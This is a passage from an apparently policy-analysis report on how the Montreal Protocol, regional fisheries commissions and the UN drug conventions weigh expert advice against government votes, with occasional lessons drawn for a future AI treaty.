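### How engineers judge the substitutes

To set dates for ending CFCs, governments needed to know whether something else could cool a refrigerator or clean a circuit board. The companies that made and used the chemicals held much of that knowledge. TEAP therefore draws on engineers and scientists from industry, alongside people from government, universities and consultancies. It has separate technical committees for uses such as foams and fire suppression. They examine whether a substitute does the job safely, what it costs and how soon an industry could switch.

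Committees that include company engineers give governments better information than lobbying does. A company can tell its own government that no substitute exists, but its engineer will find that claim harder to defend on a committee with a competitor who already sells one. Companies also benefit because their staff learn early which alternatives work. However, the experts may protect their employers. In 2025 Kuwait warned of conflicts of interest and bias in the group that would estimate developing countries' funding needs.

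TEAP's findings can matter a great deal even though they are not binding. Airlines still use halon 1301, a powerful ozone-destroying gas, to put out fires on aircraft because there is no effective alternative. In 2025 the parties asked TEAP for a new report on how much halon was left and where. As long as TEAP finds that a replacement does not work, few governments will want to be responsible for withdrawing halon from aircraft.

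Governments depart from the experts' advice more readily on money. The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs of compliance. TEAP estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The total is 57% of the panel's lowest estimate. Donors could cite the leftover money as an argument for a smaller package. A year earlier the United States had said repeatedly that the previous package was too large and that much of it would go unspent, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

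TEAP also depends on more than 150 unpaid experts, who write up to 18 reports a year. One delegate in 2025 worried about "collective burnout". The parties have since reduced the load, so two of the panel's committees, on methyl bromide and on foams, will now normally report only every two years.

### The methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide was harder to phase out than CFCs. Farmers inject it into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and for some farmers the alternatives worked less well or cost more. The parties added it to the treaty in Copenhagen in 1992. Adjustments in 1995 and 1997 brought the end date for developed countries forward to 2005. From 2003 those countries could produce and consume only 30% of their 1991 level, and from 2005 nothing beyond what the parties approved for "critical uses".

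To get an exemption, a country nominates a quantity for each use. TEAP's methyl bromide committee checks whether a feasible alternative exists and recommends an amount, and the parties decide. But under the criteria the parties adopted in 1997, the nominating country itself determines whether losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption", which makes it harder for the experts to reject a request.

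For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States nominated about 9,900 tonnes, or 39% of its 1991 level, which was more than the treaty had allowed the year before. The committee backed most of the request, but other governments objected, and the parties could not agree at their regular meeting in November 2003. At an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, they granted the United States about 8,900 tonnes, or 35%. Only about 7,700 tonnes of that could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from stocks.

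The ceiling on new supply did not follow from any expert finding about strawberries or tomatoes. It equalled 30% of the 1991 level, the limit already in force, so the parties could claim that the ban had at least not led to an increase. In November 2004 they granted the United States about 600 tonnes more. (An American court later had to consider what force such decisions have in domestic law.)

The exemptions did shrink, and the last American one, for 2016, was about 235 tonnes, less than 3% of the first. The phase-out eventually worked, but it took more than a decade longer than scheduled in 1997. The binding limit was zero on paper, but the amount farmers could use depended on negotiations held almost every year. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect the same pressure on any exemption for important uses, especially if the country requesting it also judges how important those uses are.

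### Why has the treaty worked?

The parties have phased out 99.5% of controlled ozone-destroying substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the ozone layer is healing. Controls on HFCs are at an earlier stage. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

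The adjustment procedure is only part of the explanation. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to regulate. Those companies could also profit from selling replacements. Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air without relying on what countries reported.

Trade rules gave governments a reason to join. Parties had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. The London Amendment also treated a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it had not accepted, so a country that refused to ratify an amendment risked losing its suppliers. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counts 197 ratifications for each amendment before Kigali. The Kigali Amendment's own trade ban starts only in 2033, which may be one reason 22 parties have not yet ratified it.

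The parties can also restrict trade with members. In November 2025, after North Korea had repeatedly exceeded its limits, they suspended its right to trade HCFCs with other parties. They had cautioned it at three earlier meetings. The suspension was the first such penalty in the treaty's history.

The fund has been part of the deal for developing countries since 1990. The London Amendment states that their capacity to comply will depend on financial help and access to technology. A developing country that cannot comply because it has not received this help may notify the secretariat, and the other countries cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case. This made it easier for poorer countries to accept limits that a majority could later tighten. It also means that cutting the fund could weaken the limits.

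All of these causes were present for CFCs, so their effects are easier to separate by comparing chemicals within the treaty. Methyl bromide came under the same adjustment procedure, panels and fund, but some farmers lacked good substitutes, and governments spent years bargaining over exemptions. Halon 1301 is still used on aircraft for a similar reason. Substitutes therefore seem to matter more than the voting rule, at least for the speed of a phase-out that governments have already agreed to. This is discouraging for AI, since a developer told to stop at a capability threshold may have nothing comparable to switch to.

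Measurements of HFC-23 are good, but countries dispute where the emissions come from. The gas is mainly a by-product of making HCFC-22, and over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2023, emissions exceeded the total from reported and estimated sources by 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes, equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Scientific Assessment Panel estimated that eastern China accounted for 30% to 50% of the unexplained emissions.

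At the November 2025 meeting in Nairobi, one delegation wanted the panels to report in more detail on eastern China. Others objected to singling out a region, and the parties removed the reference. China said it was working with researchers to find the sources. It also asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions and why the United States was delaying publication of its data. Some delegates recalled that the parties had been quicker to resolve an earlier case, which involved unreported emissions of a CFC between 2013 and 2019.

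Nothing in the treaty turns such a gap into a new obligation. A year later in Kigali, the parties encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, which would help trace emissions to their source. But they could not agree on operating arrangements for the host countries, and they made no decision on the stations at that meeting.

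## When do fisheries commissions follow their scientists?

Governments follow fisheries scientists most reliably when they have agreed in advance on a formula that turns data into a catch limit, and when the formula lets them catch more fish. Without a formula, they have often set limits above the advised level, in one case about twice as high. Members of most fisheries commissions can also opt out of a limit, unlike parties to the Montreal Protocol.

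### Advice, a decision and a way out

Countries that fish the same population need a common limit, because a country that cuts its catch alone mostly leaves more for its neighbours. Governments therefore set up regional commissions. Some only advise their members, but others can adopt legally binding measures based on the best scientific evidence, as Løbach (2020) explains in *Regional fisheries management organizations*. According to Galland et al. (2018), in *On the importance of clarity in scientific advice*, scientists first estimate the state of the fish population and how much boats can safely catch. The scientists only advise, and governments then negotiate a total limit and divide it into national quotas.

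A member that dislikes a commission's decision can usually object. At the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), a new measure binds members six months after notification, except those that object in time. If a majority objects, it binds no one. In 1995 a commission for the north-west Atlantic gave the European Union 3,400 of the 27,000 tonnes of Greenland halibut it allowed that year. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Canada then seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas.

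The South Pacific commission makes objecting harder. A member may object only on the grounds that a measure unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the treaty or the law of the sea. An objecting member must also adopt an alternative measure with equivalent effect, and an independent panel reviews both the objection and the alternative.

In the first case, Russia objected on 19 April 2013 to its exclusion from the shares of jack mackerel, and the panel issued its findings on 5 July, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings* (2013). The panel agreed that the commission had discriminated against Russia, but it found Russia's alternative too weak and recommended another. Ecuador objected in 2018, and one issue was whether a panel could change the total catch limit, according to *The Objection by the Republic of Ecuador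 to a Decision* (2023). Russia objected again in 2023, and that panel reported five days after its hearing, the Permanent Court of Arbitration notes.

Under this procedure, states can still opt out but must give reasons and offer a comparable alternative. Speed also matters, since a ruling on a yearly quota is of little use once the season is over. The main question in these cases was whether governments had divided the catch fairly. A panel would need different expertise to judge whether the scientists had estimated the stock correctly.

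### How governments nearly lost the Atlantic bluefin tuna

In 2006 ICCAT's scientists advised governments to hold the catch of bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean to about 15,000 tonnes or less. Governments set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, nearly twice the advised maximum. The scientists later estimated that boats caught about 50,000 tonnes in 2006 and 61,000 tonnes in 2007. The 2007 catch was therefore about twice the adopted limit and four times the advised maximum.

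An independent review that ICCAT commissioned in 2008 called the management of this stock "an international disgrace" and recommended suspending the fishery until members followed the rules. According to the conservation group Tag A Giant (2008), several governments, including Japan, warned that control would pass to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, unless ICCAT took firm action. ICCAT nevertheless set a limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, almost 50% above the recommended level according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN 2008).

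Monaco then proposed that CITES ban international trade in Atlantic bluefin. In November 2009, with that proposal pending, ICCAT's members failed to agree on closing the fishery but cut the next year's limit from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500, as RTTNews' *ICCAT Slashes Atlantic Blue-fin Tuna Fishing Quota* reported. In March 2010, CITES parties rejected the trade ban by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. Even so, ICCAT lowered the limit again, to 12,900 tonnes for 2011.

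The stock recovered, and the limit had risen to 36,000 tonnes by 2022. A second independent review had already found that management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016).

The scientific advice had been clear since at least 2006, so new advice alone cannot explain why governments changed course in 2009. The most likely cause is the threat of a trade ban, because Japan bought most of the catch and exporters stood to lose that market. The deepest cut came before the CITES vote, so the threat seems to have worked even though the vote failed. Stricter inspection and several good breeding years also helped the stock recover, and it is unclear how much of the recovery each cause explains.

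### How often do governments follow ordinary advice?

The best counts of how often governments follow scientific advice on catch limits come from European waters, where the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, recommends limits for most important stocks. Between 2001 and 2019, governments set about six in ten limits for EU waters above the advice, according to *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas*. However, the average excess fell from 39% to 10% over that period, an improvement that the count alone doesn't show.

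Whether catch limits follow scientific advice also depends on who has to agree. *Taking stock 2024* (2024), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, found that among stocks with a full scientific assessment, limits for 2024 followed the advice for 94% of those the EU manages alone but 73% of those it shares with the United Kingdom. Governments were less careful where data were poor and scientists could give only precautionary advice. Poor data are a reason for more care, though uncertain advice is also easier to dispute.

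British figures for 2026 are worse. The Grocer reports that government scientists found 31 of 79 catch limits in line with ICES advice and 46 outside it. The share in line was 39%, down from 46% a year earlier. The British count covers a wider range of stocks than ClientEarth's overall figure of 80% for 2024, so the two figures do not show a sudden drop in how often limits follow the advice.

Ministers also bargain in private. In 2020 the European Commission proposed setting 44% of catch limits above the scientific advice, and ministers often raised the proposed limits further in meetings that could last all night, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice* (2020).

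Following the advice does not guarantee healthy stocks. Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) describes research by Carmine and colleagues on regional commissions. On average, 56% of the targeted stocks in the commissions' areas were overexploited or had collapsed as of 2018. The researchers scored how well each commission managed its fisheries and found no significant link between the score and the state of the stocks. They suggest that commissions respond too slowly and often adopt good policies only after stocks have been damaged.

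### Why mackerel boats exceed a limit that states accept

Scientific advice on catch limits can fail to hold catches down even when few people dispute it, as with mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. The coastal states there argue mainly over how to divide the catch. If five governments accept the same total but claim shares that add up to 139% of it, their fleets can exceed it by 39%.

Because states set their own quotas, catches of Northeast Atlantic mackerel exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39% over 15 years, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat*. WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years* reports that catches have exceeded the advice in every year except one since 1998. ICES estimates that boats caught 1,147,407 tonnes in 2023, against advice of 782,066 tonnes.

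By 2025 the mackerel spawning stock had fallen to about 2.7 million tonnes. *Mackerel Scomber scombrus*, from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, puts the level below which the stock may fail to replace itself at about 3.1 million. ICES advised a catch of no more than 576,958 tonnes for 2025 and 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70%.

Governments then departed from the advice itself. FiskerForum (2025) reports that the EU proposed following ICES's advice, but other members of the regional commission opposed this. The Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom agreed on 299,010 tonnes for 2026, according to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*. This was 48% below the catch advised for 2025 but 71% above the catch advised for 2026. Years of overshooting had made the necessary cut deeper than governments were willing to make. ICES (2025) notes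 that the stock still has no internationally agreed long-term strategy.

### A formula agreed before the data arrive

A management procedure moves the argument from the size of each year's limit to the choice of a formula. Negotiators choose it before they know whether the next result will favour them. The method has five steps:

1. Governments agree on objectives, such as a high chance of a healthy stock, a low chance of collapse, a good catch and few sudden changes.
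2. Scientists build many computer models of the fishery. Each one makes different assumptions about facts that nobody knows well, such as how many fish there are or how quickly they breed.
3. The scientists run every candidate formula through every model, usually over several decades of simulated fishing.
4. Governments compare how well the formulas meet the objectives and adopt one.
5. On a fixed schedule, scientists enter new data into the formula, and governments adopt the result as the catch limit.

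The formula has to perform acceptably in every situation that scientists consider plausible, so it doesn't depend on one correct estimate of the stock.

For Atlantic bluefin, ICCAT (2022) wanted at least a 60% chance that each of the two stocks, eastern and western, would be neither overfished nor subject to overfishing. It also allowed at most a 15% chance that a stock would fall below a danger level. The scientists tested each candidate formula with 48 simulations of 30 years on each of 48 models, or 2,304 simulations in total. ICCAT said it made the change because it "often had difficulties" in deciding limits from its scientists' advice.

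Suppose such a formula sets a catch limit that starts at 10,000 tonnes. Surveys produce a biomass index, which tracks the total weight of fish in the sea and equals 1 at the start. The formula multiplies 10,000 tonnes by the index. When the index is below 1, it multiplies the result by the index again, so boats take a smaller proportion of a smaller stock. The limit cannot rise by more than 20% or fall by more than 35% in a year.

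| Year | Index | Formula result (tonnes) | Range the cap allows (tonnes) | Limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 15,000 | 6,500–12,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 13,000 | 7,800–14,400 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6,400 | 8,450–15,600 | 8,450 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6,400 | 5,493–10,140 | 6,400 |

In year 1 the cap limits how much more boats can catch when the index is high, since the high index might be a survey error. In year 3 it protects fishing businesses from a sudden loss, but it also leaves the limit 32% above the formula's result just when the stock has shrunk. The full cut comes a year late, and a delay like that would matter more for AI.

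ICCAT's real formula responds even more slowly. It combines five indices for each side of the Atlantic, such as catch rates and surveys of larvae, and averages them over three years. It then takes the square root of the ratio between the proposed limit and the previous one before applying the same caps of 20% and 35%. If the proposed limit were half the previous one, the limit would fall by only 29%, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. ICCAT runs the formula once every three years.

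A cap can also prevent a serious mistake. For bigeye tuna in the Indian Ocean, the formula gave a catch limit of 175,005 tonnes for 2026 to 2028, more than twice the previous limit of 80,583. According to the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC 2026), a 15% cap on increases held the new limit to 92,670 tonnes. Without the cap, the formula might have let boats more than double their catch, even though the latest assessment gave only a 46% chance that the stock was above its target size.

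### The southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin provides the longest-running test of a management procedure among the bluefin tunas. Its commission, CCSBT, whose eight members include Australia and Japan, adopted its first procedure in 2011. When the aerial survey that supplied some of the data ended, scientists designed the Cape Town Procedure to replace the first one, and the commission adopted it in 2019.

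The Cape Town Procedure aims for a 50% chance that the stock will reach 30% of its unfished level by 2035, according to World Tuna Day's *CCSBT convention area* (2026). It uses genetic samples that show how many fish are parent and offspring, the number of genetically tagged fish that boats later catch, and the catch rates of Japanese vessels. The models behind it also account for illegal and unreported fishing, CCSBT notes.

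The catch limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 tonnes for 2024–2026. In 2026 governments agreed on 23,647 tonnes for 2027–2029, the figure the scientists had recommended. CCSBT reports that the stock is now at about 28% of its unfished level, up from 23% in the 2023 assessment, and should reach its target by 2028, seven years early.

The formula sets the total catch limit but not the national shares. Governments had planned to set the new limit in 2025 but adopted it a year later, when they also agreed on shares. Indonesia had pressed for a bigger share but failed to get it in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). Boats also sometimes exceed the quotas. CCSBT (2025) found that Indonesia caught more than its quota in 2019 and 2020, and Indonesia had to repay 91.3 tonnes a year until 2026.

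This is the best record of any formula for bluefin, but the procedure has been easy for governments to accept because it has never cut the limit since 2011, only raised it or left it unchanged. The commission also has only eight members, compared with 55 at ICCAT, and it decides unanimously, with no right to opt out afterwards.

Bigeye tuna provide some evidence that governments will accept smaller catches. The Indian Ocean formula first produced a catch limit of 80,583 tonnes for 2024 and 2025, 15% below the 2021 catch, and the commission adopted it.

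### What happens when the formula no longer fits?

No set of simulations can cover every event, so procedures include a clause for "exceptional circumstances" that lets governments set the formula aside when something untested happens. Governments can also use the clause to escape an unwelcome result. How easily they can do this depends largely on who may invoke the clause and how precisely the rules define "exceptional circumstances".

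ICCAT (2023) gives the job to its scientists, who check every year for three kinds of problem:

- The stock or the fishery is in a state that the tests did not treat as plausible. One sign is a combined index outside the range that covers 95% of the simulated results.
- Data are missing, for example three or more of the ten indices in one year.
- Boats have caught at least 20% more than the formula allowed.

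Before such a finding can cancel the limit, the scientists must decide whether the problem makes the formula unusable and, if so, offer other options. If they then advise action because a stock is declining, and governments cannot agree on what to do, the limit falls by 10% the following year. This is a true automatic trigger, because a government that wants to protect its fleet cannot prevent the cut simply by blocking agreement. However, 10% may be less than the scientists think necessary.

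The clause has worked well for southern bluefin tuna. In 2025 the scientists identified exceptional circumstances because the tagging programme had changed and its future was uncertain, but concluded that they could still use the formula (CCSBT 2025). In 2026 an unusually high catch rate again met the definition of exceptional circumstances, but CCSBT reports that the scientists judged the risk to the stock to be low and left their advice unchanged.

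### The first cut that ICCAT's formula produced

ICCAT's formula for bluefin catch limits was easy for governments to accept at first because it required no cuts. For 2023 to 2025, it raised the eastern limit from 36,000 to 40,570 tonnes and left the western limit at 2,726 tonnes, and governments adopted both. In 2025, it raised the eastern limit again but cut the western limit by 6%, to 2,568 tonnes.

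By then the scientists had a new genetic estimate of the western stock. They sampled about 9,000 adults and 4,000 larvae and found 56 parent-offspring pairs. Fewer matches in a sample suggest a larger population. Adding the result to their models raised the median estimate of the stock's size in 2016 from about 0.7 to 1.0 times the target, according to a presentation by ICCAT (2025).

The scientists could not agree whether this was an exceptional circumstance. Some argued that the clause did not apply because the new estimate was within the range they had already tested. Others replied that the estimate changed their understanding of the stock enough to affect how well the formula would work. The committee therefore offered two limits, one from the adopted formula and one from an updated version. An early calculation with the new data had produced a 5% rise instead of the 6% cut.

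Governments kept the old formula but set the western limit at 3,081.6 tonnes, exactly 20% above the formula's figure and 13% above the previous limit. ICCAT (2025) justified this by noting that a catch up to 20% above that figure does not count as exceptional. But the 20% was a tolerance for boats that overshoot a limit, and according to the rules, a smaller excess carries the same potential harm. Governments used the whole tolerance as extra quota, which left no room for boats to overshoot.

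Conservation groups criticised both the quota and how it was set. Harveststrategies.org objected that the scientists had revised the formula before deciding whether they had grounds to, and WWF blamed political pressure, according to the blog post *ICCAT increases western Atlantic bluefin quota, to mixed reviews* (One Angler's Voyage, 2025). The blogger thinks the increase will probably do the tuna little harm, because they are abundant, and worries more that governments will find it easier to ignore the next result.

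The departure had some scientific support. Good evidence pointed to more fish, and some of the scientists thought it justified a change. But the departure does show that the wording of an obligation may matter little. ICCAT's rule states that governments "shall then adopt" limits based on the formula unless the scientists identify exceptional circumstances. The southern bluefin rule states only that the procedure "shall be used to guide" the limit (CCSBT 2025), yet the governments bound by it have followed it more closely.

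Another dispute soon arose over which catches count toward the new western limit. The United States planned to count only commercial catches against its quota of about 1,510 tonnes and to report recreational catches separately. The European Union objected that the limit covers all catches, because the formula accounts for all fish killed by fishing. If boats took the full commercial quotas and anglers caught more, the total would pass 3,081.6 tonnes. ICCAT has said that exceeding this amount would itself be an exceptional circumstance.

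Elsewhere governments have changed a procedure at the outset. In 2026 the two commissions that manage Pacific bluefin agreed on an interim procedure after negotiations had stalled in July. The total limit will rise from 23,287 to 27,399 tonnes a year for 2027 and 2028, according to AgNavigator's *Tuna talks progress* (2026). Members loosened the cap on changes to the limit for those two years. According to a record of the talks by WCPFC, one of the commissions, Pew urged members not to make such ad hoc changes again and to follow the formula when it requires cuts.

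ICCAT has promised to set its limits for 2029 to 2031 "strictly in accordance" with its procedure. It will adopt them in 2028, when it is also due to review the formula and may revise it.

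## How do the drug treaties split findings from votes?

Under the UN drug treaties, scientists judge how harmful and how useful a substance is, and governments then vote on whether to control it. This works smoothly for new synthetic drugs that nobody defends. But governments rejected most of the scientists' recommendations on cannabis. In the case of coca leaf, the scientists settled a question that was as much legal as medical.

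The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers opioids, cannabis and cocaine, among others. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives, many of which are also sold as medicines. A 1988 convention against trafficking adds controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs.

All three drug treaties work through lists. The 1961 and 1971 treaties call these lists schedules, as the chemical weapons treaty does. Adding a substance to a schedule obliges every party to control it. When a drug is in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, governments must limit it to medical and scientific uses, license those who make or trade it, and punish anyone who deals in it outside those rules. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, decides which substances to add. More than 180 states are parties to the 1961 convention, so most of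 them take on new duties without a vote.

### From a notification to a vote

A substance normally reaches a schedule in five steps:

1. A government or the WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General that a substance may need control, or a different level of control.
2. Outside researchers write a critical review of the evidence under 19 fixed headings, which include toxicity, dependence and how easily someone could convert the substance into a controlled drug. The WHO also sends governments a questionnaire. Before the October 2025 round, 91 countries answered it, according to CND Blog (2025), which publishes accounts of the UN drug meetings.
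3. The WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of specialists in fields such as pharmacology and psychiatry, considers the review and agrees on a recommendation. It works by consensus and usually postpones a decision if members disagree.
4. The WHO's Director-General sends the recommendation to the Secretary-General, who passes it to governments.
5. The Commission votes, usually at its main session in March.

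The treaties differ in how much the WHO's recommendation constrains the vote. Under Article 3 of the 1961 convention (United Nations, 1961), the Commission can accept or reject the recommendation by a simple majority, but it cannot choose a different schedule or act without a recommendation.

The 1971 convention gives governments more choice and the scientists' findings more formal weight. The WHO assesses how likely people are to abuse a substance, how serious the resulting harm is and how useful the substance is in medicine. These assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", according to the official text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1993). The Commission must also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and a change needs the support of two thirds of its members.

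A determinative finding therefore limits the reasons governments can give for their votes more than it limits how they vote. A government could accept that a sedative causes dependence and still vote against controlling it, for instance because the paperwork would keep the drug out of rural clinics.

For precursors, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), whose 13 members serve as individuals, takes the scientific role. Its assessment is determinative on scientific matters too, but the drafters required it to consider how a listing would affect lawful trade as well as the danger, because solvents and acids have many ordinary uses.

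| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention | 1988 convention (precursors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the substance | WHO | WHO | INCB |
| Votes needed if all 53 members vote | 27 | 36 | 36 |
| When a change binds a party | On receiving notice | 180 days after notice | 180 days after notice |
| Opt-out | None | Partial | None |
| Time to appeal | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days |

Any party can appeal to the UN Economic and Social Council, which may confirm, alter or reverse the decision. The Council is also made up of governments, so an appeal is a second political review without a new scientific assessment.

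The opt-out in the 1971 convention is narrow. A government may declare within the 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying some of the controls on a newly listed substance, and it must give reasons. A government that opts out must still license manufacturers and traders and punish breaches.

### Cannabis passed by two votes

For 59 years cannabis was in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 convention. Schedule IV is for drugs such as heroin that governments consider especially dangerous and of little medical value. UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful* notes that the listing discouraged medical use. The WHO's committee concluded that cannabis did not belong in Schedule IV because it was less dangerous than the other drugs there and had some medical uses. The WHO wanted looser control partly to make medical research easier,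 according to DW's *UN drug agency votes to loosen control on cannabis* (2020).

Governments argued about the January 2019 recommendation for almost two years. On 2 December 2020 they accepted it by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, as the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020) records. If one supporter had voted no, the vote would have tied 26–26 and the proposal would have failed.

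The same vote would have failed under the 1971 convention, which requires two thirds of the 53 members, or 36, to support a change. The cannabis proposal got 27 votes. Any 18 members can block a change by voting no, abstaining or staying away. A two-thirds rule makes it harder to impose controls, and equally hard to remove controls that the evidence no longer supports.

In December 2026 the new government of Hungary, one of the 25 opponents, disavowed the country's votes against two of the WHO's cannabis recommendations and acknowledged that those votes had broken an agreed EU position, according to *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals* (2026). Hungary's support would have made the result 28 to 24, still eight votes short of two thirds.

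The decision had a limited effect despite the long argument over it. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so the treaty still forbids recreational use. Even under Schedule IV, each government judged for itself whether conditions in its country called for a complete ban.

The WHO's other cannabis proposals did worse. Governments refused, for example, to move THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, from the 1971 convention to the 1961 one, which already covered the plant. TASS's *UN rejects 5 out of 6 WHO recommendations on cannabis control* reports that Russia's envoy counted five of the six recommendations as rejected and concluded that the WHO's experts should coordinate more closely with the INCB and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). That would involve those bodies before the scientists had given their advice.

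### Ketamine stayed off the schedules

In 2014 China asked for international controls on ketamine, an anaesthetic also taken recreationally. It first proposed Schedule I of the 1971 convention, the strictest, and later Schedule IV, the mildest. The WHO's committee advised against both. It did not think abuse posed a large enough risk to health worldwide, and it warned that controls could deprive patients in poor countries of surgery, because ketamine is often the only anaesthetic their hospitals can use.

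In March 2015 the Commission postponed the question without a vote and asked the WHO for more information. The committee repeated its advice later that year. Jelsma and Walsh's *Coca review denouement* credits the committee's work with preventing a listing. China would also have needed 36 votes, so the advice may not have been the only obstacle.

The committee stayed within its mandate when it weighed a cost of controlling ketamine. Under the 1971 convention, the WHO assesses how useful a substance is in medicine, and the main cost of control was medical. Experts have a harder task when control would harm a culture or reduce farmers' incomes.

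### Coca leaf never reached a vote

Coca leaf typically contains between 0.2% and 0.8% cocaine. People in the Andes have chewed it or drunk it as tea for thousands of years. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) compares its effect to that of coffee. The leaf is in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, alongside purified cocaine. Bolivia asked for a review in June 2023, and Colombia backed the request a year later.

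The WHO commissioned four teams of researchers, who spent more than a year reviewing the literature on coca leaf. They found no evidence that the leaf causes clinically meaningful harm to public health, and little potential for dependence. The expert committee met in October 2025 and accepted that chewing coca or drinking the tea did not appear to pose a serious risk. It still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I, because people can easily and profitably make cocaine from it.

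The recommendation depends on the word "convertible", because the 1961 convention allows control of a harmless substance if it is convertible into a drug. Critics take this to mean a chemical change, as when a laboratory turns thebaine, a compound in some poppies, into morphine. Coca leaf already contains cocaine, and the WHO's own review said the cocaine is extracted with a solvent, which leaves the molecule unchanged. Jelsma and Walsh add that the committee had never used the convertibility argument in its reviews of other plants, including cannabis and khat.

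The WHO official responsible, Deus Mubangizi, defended the broader reading at a meeting in Vienna that December. According to CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations* (2025), he said the committee had followed long-standing WHO guidance, which covers any practicable and profitable way to "transform" a substance into a controlled drug. He also argued that the spirit of the treaty was to control anything people could readily turn into something dangerous.

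His reading fits the purpose of drug control and has some precedent. In 1992 the committee called the leaf appropriately scheduled because cocaine is "readily extractable" from it. But pharmacology cannot establish whether "convertible" includes "extractable". Although his government welcomed the outcome, the American delegate raised this point in Vienna and asked whether the committee had taken legal advice. WHO officials replied that it had heard from WHO's own lawyers and from the INCB and UNODC, but they did not explain the legal reasoning in any detail. An AI treaty would raise a similar question about a model that is safe as released but easy to modify into a dangerous one.

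The dispute over consequences was also hard to confine to science. The committee thought that weaker controls on coca leaf could seriously endanger public health, given the growth of the cocaine market. Jelsma and Walsh, who have long argued for reform, reply that other articles of the treaties would still restrict coca growing and cocaine production. They also calculate that extracting one kilogram of cocaine from coca tea would take about 700,000 tea bags and cost almost $90,000, while a kilogram sells wholesale in Europe for about $20,000. This is a good answer to fears about tea sold in supermarkets, but it doesn't show what would happen if companies could ship dried leaf in bulk.

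Governments did not get to weigh these arguments. Because the WHO had recommended no change, the Commission had nothing to vote on in March 2026, so the leaf stayed under its existing controls and there was no decision to appeal. The WHO (2026) later described the Commission as having confirmed the conclusion. Under the 1961 convention, the experts can therefore stop a control from being lifted, although they can never impose one on their own.

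### How quickly can the schedules follow new opioids?

New synthetic drugs cause few such disputes. In March 2025 the Commission listed five of them and one medicine on the WHO's advice (WHO, 2025). A year later it added MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic imitation of cannabis, and two nitazenes, which are very potent synthetic opioids. None of the three had a recognised medical use, so no hospital or company had much reason to object.

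The calendar causes more delay than the voting. The committee considers substances in October and the Commission votes the following March, so those three went from review to listing in about five months. But an opioid that first appeared in November 2025 would have missed that round. The committee could not have reviewed it until October 2026, and the Commission could not have voted until March 2027, 16 months after it appeared.

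Substances can also circulate for years before anyone asks for a review. Governments first reported MDMB-FUBINACA to UNODC's early warning system in 2015, eleven years before it was listed. That gap exaggerates the delay, because the drug was rare for most of that time. UNODC notes that only four countries reported it in 2023 and 17 did in 2024. Counting from 2024, when the drug spread, the process took about two years.

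Meanwhile, manufacturers can alter a molecule and sell a version that is not on any list. According to UNODC, the early warning system has recorded 1,444 new psychoactive substances, while the Commission listed eight in 2025 and 2026 combined. Many of the others never spread far enough to need international control, but the committee's agenda for October 2026 included three more synthetic opioids, one of them another nitazene.

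The 1961 convention lets the Commission act faster by ordering all parties to apply Schedule I controls provisionally while the WHO is still reviewing a substance. Governments hold this emergency power through the Commission, whereas some AI treaty drafts would give a comparable power to the head of the technical body.

### Has the line between fact and policy held?

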